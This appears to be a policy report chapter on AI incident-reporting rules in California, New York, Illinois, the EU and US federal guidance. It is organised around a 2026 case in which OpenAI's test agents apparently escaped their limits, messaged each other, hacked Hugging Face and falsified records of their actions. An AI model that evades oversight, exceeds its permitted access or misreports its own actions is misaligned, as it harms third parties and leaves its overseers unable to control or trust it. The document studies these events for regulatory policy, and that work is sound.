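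Bank regulators have partial remedies for examiners becoming too close to the banks they supervise. They move lead examiners to other banks after several years, and senior examiners who leave an agency generally must wait a year before taking a job at a bank they have just supervised. OpenAI's agreements also provide for cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. Rotation will be harder for AI evaluators because there are so few of them. METR lists 27 technical staff. If it replaced all six people at Anthropic every year, it would run out of new ones in under five years, even if it sent no one to OpenAI.

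## Mandatory reporting laws tested by the incidents of 2026

METR can work inside a laboratory only by invitation, but a law can require a developer to tell the government what went wrong. California and the European Union both had such laws in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the attack to them. OpenAI did notify the EU, though lawyers disagree about whether it had to.

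### Who must report what

California's SB 53 covers frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Their developers must report any "critical safety incident". The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

- Someone accesses, changes or copies the model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs) without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
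- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such risks by the same 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage as in its whistleblower rules.
- Loss of control of the model causes death or bodily injury.
- The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

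The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. If it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. It can amend its report later, so it has no good reason to wait until it understands the cause. The form needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. Reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but the office can pass them to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies.

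Members of the public can also report incidents to the office, but it only has to review reports from developers. The mother in the pharmacy example could report her child's overdose, but a misread label is not a critical safety incident.

From January 2027 the office must produce an annual summary that anonymises and combines the incidents it has reviewed. The reporting threshold is so high that there may be only one or two incidents a year, or none, which would be too few for a combined summary to be useful. Leaving out the company's name also won't hide its identity if the incident was widely reported.

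New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027 and cut the reporting deadline to 72 hours. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that New York's law will apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes both laws as inspired by California's.

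The EU's AI Act has a broader category, the "serious incident". It covers an AI failure that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must report such incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold.

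A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, defines "undue delay" in days. Developers have two days to report an incident affecting critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. Separate rules cover high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. EU officials who receive reports under either set of rules must protect trade secrets and other confidential information.

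| Rules | Who reports | What they report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in an emergency |
| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | Large frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | State authorities |
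| EU, general-purpose models | Developers of models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | Without undue delay (two to 15 days under the code) | AI Office |
| EU, high-risk systems | The system's provider | Serious incidents | At most 15 days, less for deaths and critical infrastructure | National authorities |

### Why California did not require a report

According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said that the attack on Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The attack clearly fails the first three tests. Nobody died or was injured, which rules out the categories for weights and for loss of control, although OpenAI had lost control of its agents. The agents did two of the things on the law's list of catastrophic behaviour, since they evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack without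 meaningful human oversight, but nothing suggests that the damage came near $1 billion.

The deception criterion is harder to dismiss. Some of the agents had falsified records of their own actions, and OpenAI had designed the tests to measure hacking, not deceit, which arguably meets the first half of the definition. The second half requires a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but the falsifications METR found were small and obvious. The state's conclusion is reasonable, but another official could have reached the opposite one.

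SB 53 might have covered the attack if legislators had not narrowed it. An earlier California Senate press release gave "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of what companies would have to report. According to a California Legislature analysis, late amendments then limited some categories to incidents "that actually result in harm". The essay *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* identifies the requirement of death or bodily injury as one of these changes.

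Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told Pho's publication that the governor should have accepted an earlier bill, SB 1047. That bill would have required a report within 72 hours of any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested.

Legislators had a reason to keep the law modest. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier*, which compares the three state laws, argues for starting with mandatory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Ziosi and colleagues likewise describe SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy. By that standard, the threshold is a serious mistake because it excluded the year's best evidence.

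A wider definition would have helped prevent the attack only if the deadline had also been short. The table below assumes that a law made each of OpenAI's earlier sightings reportable and that the deadline ran from the day any employee noticed. The agents first stole secrets from Hugging Face on 11 July.

| What staff noticed | When | Report due in 72 hours | Report due in 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
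| Agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet | About 26 May | 29 May | 10 June |
| The message board, after a network scan | 27 June | 30 June | 12 July |
| Intruders with administrator access | 5 July | 8 July | 20 July |
| Activity that led to the discovery of the attack | 19 July | 22 July | 3 August |

The government would have received three reports before the theft under a 72-hour deadline and one under a 15-day deadline. Officials would not have learned from any of them that Hugging Face was the target, but an official who read the June report could have asked OpenAI why the test was still running.

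### A disputed duty in Europe

Whether OpenAI owed the EU a report depends first on which models the AI Act covers. The Act regulates models that a company places on the European market, and it largely exempts research and testing before then. Most of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. But some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI was already selling that model in Europe, the case for a duty to report is much stronger.

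The reporting duty also applies only if the attack was serious enough. It killed nobody, and Hugging Face is not obviously critical infrastructure. The theft of secrets could count as serious harm to property or, if the secrets exposed personal data, as a breach of fundamental rights. The code of practice fits best, since it expressly mentions serious cybersecurity breaches. But signing the code is voluntary, and the code can't extend the Act to models the Act doesn't cover.

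In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that OpenAI had to report the attack, but that future incidents may fall outside the Act. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) is less sure that OpenAI had to report the attack. OpenAI's decision to file doesn't show that it had to, since a company whose failure is already in the news gains little by insisting that it could have stayed silent.

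OpenAI was less forthcoming about events that attracted less attention. In September 2026, outside security researchers reported that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online library of software, in May. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report about this, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI also had not reported that its agents had used a German-language website as an improvised forum. OpenAI said the agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and public information, and that it could not confirm the claim that they had looked for security holes.

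Euractiv presented the RubyGems case as a breach of the rules in its headline, but acknowledged in the article that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. If OpenAI's description of the incident is accurate, the company probably had no duty to report it. But OpenAI also decided whether to file a report, which would have let the AI Office check that description.

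The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews article, reports that the office had found the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered about their summer incidents insufficient. A request for information is an early step and does not mean that either company broke the law, although Euronews called this an investigation.

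### Control incidents and near misses in Washington

On 9 October, the day Anthropic made its visa applications public, a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. Aydogan (2026) reports in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that the task force described disclosure as a national security obligation but named no penalty or means of enforcement. Hoefer recounts that at its first formal meeting a few days later, the task force assigned Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a reporting process.

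Three federal agencies, NIST, the NSA and CISA, then published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). NIST sets technical standards, the NSA is an intelligence agency and CISA protects civilian computer networks. Their ten voluntary practices cover the training and testing of agents, from limiting network access to notifying the government. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the document the most detailed federal guidance yet on securing AI test environments. The US government issued it within about a week of an order that carried no penalties.

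Companies may comply anyway, because they saw the government take Fable 5 offline with export controls in June and know it can hurt them without a reporting law. But fear of an unpredictable reaction might also encourage a company to say less. A proper federal mandate could take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure in 2022, and the rule to implement it was still awaiting White House review in November 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*).

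The guidance's best contribution is its definitions of two terms. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise either the limits its operator set on the task or the means of human oversight. An event can qualify even if it harms nobody outside the company. The limits can be implicit, which matters because developers can't list every forbidden action in advance. A "control near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

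Actions that an attacker caused do not count as uninstructed. If hidden text in an email hijacks an agent, this may be an ordinary cybersecurity incident but not a control incident. The distinction helps engineers because a cybersecurity incident calls for better protection against outsiders, while a control incident calls for a better-behaved model or tighter limits. It can be hard to apply on the first day, when nobody knows whether an attacker was involved.

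The three sets of rules give different answers for the same events:

| Event | California | EU | Federal guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents exchange messages and reach the internet, May | No report | Probably no report | Control incident, if significant |
| The rebuilt server blocks three attempts to reach outside addresses, 6 July | No report | No report | Near miss |
| Attack on Hugging Face | No report, according to the state | Disputed | Control incident |
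| A chatbot's wrong dose puts a child in hospital | No report | Probably a serious incident, if the Act covers the model | Neither |

The pharmacy's chatbot falls outside the federal definitions because it stayed within its task but did it badly. These definitions work much better than California's for agents that break out, but they don't cover a model that gives harmful answers.

California could make the federal guidance binding on some companies. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as the state's own. A developer can then choose to follow that document instead of the state's reporting rules, and a developer that makes this choice violates SB 53 if it doesn't follow the document. Because the choice is optional, the guidance would bind only companies that prefer one national procedure.

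### GovAI's seven recommendations

The attack on Hugging Face led the research organisation GovAI to propose changes to both the American state laws and the EU's rules. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026, makes seven recommendations:

1. Require companies to report near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use.
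3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to tell whose agent did something.
5. Specify what data developers must keep.
6. Encourage early and candid reports by trying out safe harbours for companies.
7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The second would settle the argument in Europe about unreleased models. It would change less in California, where the reporting form already has a question about internal use and the obstacle is the requirement of death, injury or catastrophe. The fourth would have helped Hugging Face. If the agents' traffic had carried a reliable identifier, Hugging Face could have called OpenAI as soon as it found the break-in. Agents that falsify records might remove the identifier, so the developer's network would have to add it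 somewhere the agents can't reach.

An independent investigator with a legal mandate could have examined OpenAI's own response, which METR's visit did not cover, including the advice to continue the test in June. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, as Morrison Foerster explained in July 2026, but an annual audit serves a different purpose from an investigation of one event. The audit could come many months after the attack, when memories have faded and the company may have deleted some of the logs.

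The recommendations on near misses and safe harbours are the most debatable. Including near misses could produce more reports than anyone can read, and a safe harbour could protect a company that deserves punishment.

### Eighty reports or 240,000

California alleges 80 or more losses of control in its lawsuit, which gives a rough guide to the number of reports. If ten developers each reported 80 such events a year and an official spent two hours on each, the 800 reports would take 1,600 hours, or about one person's working year. A state or federal office could easily manage that.

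If AI had 300 near misses for every control incident, the highest ratio that Wei and Heim cite from other industries, the same developers would file 240,000 near-miss reports, and reading them would take 300 officials. The true ratio for AI could be lower, or it could be higher because an agent can try a blocked address thousands of times in an hour.

Developers could file fewer reports by reporting causes instead of attempts. The agents on OpenAI's message board shared one channel and one weakness, so one report would cover them all. For minor near misses, each developer could send a monthly summary with the number of each kind, the number of test runs and a few complete transcripts. Ten developers would then send 120 summaries a year. If an agent gets past a boundary, the developer should still report that event individually within 72 hours.

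A summary gives the company more freedom to make a frightening event look routine. In June, OpenAI might have listed the message board under "unexpected use of internal software". Auditors could reduce this risk by reclassifying a random sample of the original alerts. If they put many more in the serious categories than the company did, the regulator would know not to trust the company's summaries.

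### When a candid report becomes evidence

McGregor warned that an honest account of a failure can help a plaintiff, and Hoefer adds that regulators and prosecutors could use it too. California's lawsuit against OpenAI justifies this worry. The state argues that a lack of safeguards led to the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026), and its complaint draws on OpenAI's published account and what OpenAI allegedly admitted to the attorney general's office.

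OpenAI might well have faced a lawsuit even if it had published nothing, because Hugging Face had announced the break-in and the state has subpoena powers. But the next company to find an incident that no outsider has noticed will have different incentives. Suppose, with invented figures, that a candid report makes the company five percentage points more likely to lose a $200 million lawsuit. The report then costs it $10 million on average. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so if there is a one in five chance that anyone discovers the company's silence, staying silent costs at most $200,000 on average. A fine would have to exceed $50 million to make silence, on its own, more expensive than reporting.

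The calculation leaves out the damage to a company if its failure to report is discovered. Cruise's fines were small, but its omission contributed to the loss of its California permits. Employees can also report an incident that their company has concealed. These are good reasons for an honest company to file, but a company under pressure may still hope that nobody finds out.

SB 53's confidentiality rule keeps reports from journalists and competitors, but it would not stop a court from ordering a company to produce its own copy in a lawsuit. The law also does less than NASA's reporting system for pilots to separate the people who receive reports from those who can punish the company, because the Office of Emergency Services may pass reports to other state agencies.

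IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, an earlier proposal from a policy research institute, recommended protecting companies from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. For voluntary schemes, it also suggested that developers pay a deposit and get it back in stages if they participate in good faith. An advantage of a deposit is that the company can lose money even if nobody can prove a particular violation. But the official judging good faith would need access to the company's records. Otherwise, a developer could recover its deposit by reporting harmless incidents and hiding serious ones.

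The best safe harbour would protect the report but still allow legal action over the event. A state could promise not to use a complete report filed on time as evidence when seeking civil penalties, but it could still prove the same facts from logs and witnesses. The victim could still sue for its losses. The company would lose the protection if it left out something important, filed late or had acted recklessly. In the invented example, if this cut the added risk of losing from 5 percentage points to 0.05, reporting would cost the company $100,000 on average, half as much as staying silent.

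Protecting reports would make some penalties harder to win. If a regulator learned of a failure only from the protected report, and the logs no longer existed, the company might escape punishment. That seems acceptable for near misses, where nobody has suffered harm and the regulator would otherwise know nothing. It is much harder to accept when an agent has broken into another company. GovAI's suggestion of a pilot is therefore sensible, and the pilot should start with near misses.

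Companies' behaviour before the lawsuit is poor evidence of how they will behave after it. OpenAI published its technical report in August and Anthropic disclosed the visa applications in October, both without a safe harbour. Regulators will learn more by checking whether the companies' accounts become shorter and vaguer in 2027, especially about what staff knew and when.

### Who reads the reports

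The Office of Emergency Services must review what developers send it, but SB 53 gives it no power to stop a test or order a repair. The office's usefulness will depend on whether its staff can recognise an important report and persuade someone else to act. Ziosi and colleagues list how to triage incident information among the choices California still has to make, more than ten months after the law took effect. The state has begun to recruit people who know the subject, including Michael Chen, who co-wrote the report with Ziosi and has since joined the office.

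Large developers must also send the office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries could be valuable when read alongside incident reports. If a developer's summary described its test environments as secure a month before an incident report about an escape, a competent reader who saw both would want to know what had changed. But SB 53 tells the office to limit access to the summaries to staff who need them.

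Europe's AI Office has more authority, since it can demand information and fine developers. It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser. It sent its first requests 34 days after OpenAI admitted its role in the attack, a delay that was partly unavoidable because the Office's powers began only on 2 August. Although a month is fast for a legal inquiry, it is much too slow to help a victim. The federal guidance lists contacting affected parties as a separate practice from notifying the government. It also advises developers to set up a channel where affected outsiders can report.

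In Washington, it was still unclear who should receive reports. In May, NIST had held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 people from government, industry and universities. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announced the findings in November, listed information sharing and clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users as future work. Michael's process might give companies one place to report. Until then, a developer could reasonably wonder whether to call the task force, one of the three agencies or all of them.

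### OpenAI's request and the developers that the laws miss

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, saying the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI had opposed the law before its agents attacked Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A cynical explanation is that large companies like rules that smaller competitors cannot afford. This explanation is stronger for audits than for incident reports, since California's reporting form has four parts and a start-up that trains a frontier model can afford to fill it in.

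A good test of OpenAI's request is whether the company would support deleting the words "causing death or bodily injury" from the rule on loss of control. That change would have made the July attack and many of the 80 or more events in the state's complaint reportable. It would embarrass OpenAI somewhat and its competitors about as much, since Anthropic's and Google's models have also broken into other companies.

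Even a stronger SB 53 would not cover models below its computing threshold. The Legislature acknowledged in the law that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future and need further legislation. SB 53 only encourages developers to report incidents with such models. The threshold keeps the rules from applying to universities and small businesses, but a model just below it can be nearly as capable as one just above it.

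Developers of open-weight models have no transcripts of what those models do on other people's computers. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so the deadline never starts if the developer doesn't learn of the incident. Laws could instead make whoever runs a powerful open-weight model responsible for reporting its break-outs. This would work for a cloud company or a large business with staff and logs, but it would do little about a criminal who runs the model at home.

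Deployers are easier to reach. The federal guidance says its practices may also apply to organisations that deploy advanced agents, and the EU's AI Office has opened a complaint tool and a reporting channel for businesses that build on general-purpose models. None of these requires the pharmacy to report anything. A modest duty would be enough in its case. If a customer says a chatbot's answer put someone in hospital, the business should have to send the developer the conversation, with personal details removed, and the model's version within a few days. The developer would then count the cases from all its customers and tell the regulator when it saw a pattern.
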